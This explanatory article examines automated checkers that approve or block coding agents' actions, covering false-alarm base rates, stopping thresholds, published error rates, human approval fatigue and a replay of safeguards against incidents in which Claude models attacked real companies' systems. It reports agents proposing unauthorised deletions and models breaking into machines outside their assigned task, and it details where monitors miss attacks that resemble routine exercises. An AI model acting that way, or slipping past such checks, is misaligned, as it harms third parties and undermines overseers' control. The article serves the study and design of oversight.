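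The reviewer also needs to know whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files inside a project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. On a severity scale Anthropic uses, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10 and deleting rows from a live database scores 7. A working backup makes a deletion much less serious, but it doesn't help if the agent publishes a password. Someone also has to confirm that the backup exists before the command runs.

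Whether the user authorised an action is harder to judge than whether the action is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes dangerous actions that auto mode's checker wrongly approved. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

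An action can be unauthorised even if it can be undone. For example, deleting a colleague's files without permission is wrong even if she can restore them. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the checker in OpenAI's Codex rated 76 actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, nearly always because it rated the effects as small or reversible.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer, so its stated reason is useful only if the reviewer can check it against something else. For example, the reviewer can check a claim that the user approved a deletion against the user's messages, and a claim that nobody uses a file against the access records. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations.

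### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A checker catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The checker raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or 0.9%. If one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the same checker would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 49% would be real. The checker's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't use accuracy alone to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

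Facts about the flagged action can help show whether an alarm is real. Suppose 40 of the 95 real alarms concern commands that could delete live data, and 10 of the 9,999 false ones do. An alarm about such a command then has an 80% chance of being real (40 out of 50). If the user has ordered a freeze that is still in force, the command is unauthorised whatever share of alarms is real.

People who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes done this with automated warnings about flawed training exercises, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings weren't about agents' actions, but a reviewer who handles 100 false alarms for every real one faces the same temptation.

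### Thresholds and samples

An alarm doesn't have to be probably right to justify stopping an action. If a harmful action costs H, a needless stop costs C, and p is the probability of harm, stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

p > C / (C + H)

If a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping an action is about 0.1%. The 0.9% in the example is well above that, so with no further information the checker should stop all 10,094 actions. Any one of those alarms is still not enough evidence to conclude that the agent had misbehaved.

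Error rates are the right evidence for choosing a threshold. Anthropic's checker has a fast first stage that blocks readily and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. Over the same million actions, adding the second stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is a good trade if missing a dangerous action is less than about 8,000 times as bad as a needless stop. This calculation doesn't require studying any particular action.

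Needless stops do little harm when the agent can find another way to do the task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can affect. The checker reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

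For reversible, low-stakes actions, an overseer can skip the advance check and review a random sample afterwards. If she examines 300 file edits and finds none harmful, she can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 1%. That may be good enough when she can restore any file in a minute, but not when an agent is deleting live databases, where a 1% rate of harm would be a disaster. Before July 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its tests after the runs had finished, which was too late to prevent its models' attacks on companies.

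### Published error rates

The published results for current products vary enormously:

| Product and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's test | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI's test | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, ambiguous requests | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, ambiguous requests | 80% | 31% |

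Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample excludes harmful actions nobody noticed. OpenAI's 9.7% comes from invented cases, and its 0.9% is the share of requests that the checker denied although users had approved them.

The last three rows are from Yang and colleagues. They used 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which were designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposes deleting someone else's and the checker approves.

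It's debatable whether these are the checkers' mistakes. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule forbidding them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. But a careful colleague would have asked whose files the user meant, and when authorisation is unclear, a checker can block the action until the agent asks.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents themselves then proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs. Stronger checker models didn't reliably help without the rules. The added rules came from the answer key and were complete, whereas real users will forget some. But a clear statement of what the agent may touch still looks like the easiest safeguard.

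A checker's verdict on the same action can also change when the check is repeated. In the study, the Claude Code checker judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### How carefully people review

The traditional alternative is to ask the user before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them.

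An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

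The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the decline over a session is unsurprising in people who have clicked "approve" dozens of times.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

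People seem more willing to object when the question is less routine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. It therefore makes sense to save human attention for a few consequential decisions. Automatic checking is now Claude Code's default mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

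### Testing the safeguards on the Claude incidents

The Claude models that broke into real systems ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Anthropic later applied several of these safeguards to the records of the first three incidents. Claude Code's checker would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's.

These percentages don't measure the chance of preventing harm, because one denial at the right moment can end an attack and denying many harmless searches may change nothing. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic thinks the checker would have stopped both.

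The research model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, but it might not have received one in time. If the checker denied a random 7% of its actions, the model would have a 48% chance of completing any 10 actions without a denial. Anthropic suspects the denial rate was so low because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which the checker has instructions to allow. The model's assigned task was to break into a machine, and the action was wrong only because this machine belonged to someone else.

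A different safeguard, which stops customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three runs, but it reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the models had done anything wrong. It would therefore have blocked legitimate tests too. Anthropic's newest monitor, which stops a model from leaving its test environment and alerts a person, also catches the incidents reliably. But Anthropic built it after learning of them, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

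Anthropic doesn't use the Claude Code checker in cybersecurity tests because the checker raises too many alarms there, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Without that number, readers can't tell whether denying 66% of Mythos 5's actions would have made the run stand out from harmless ones.
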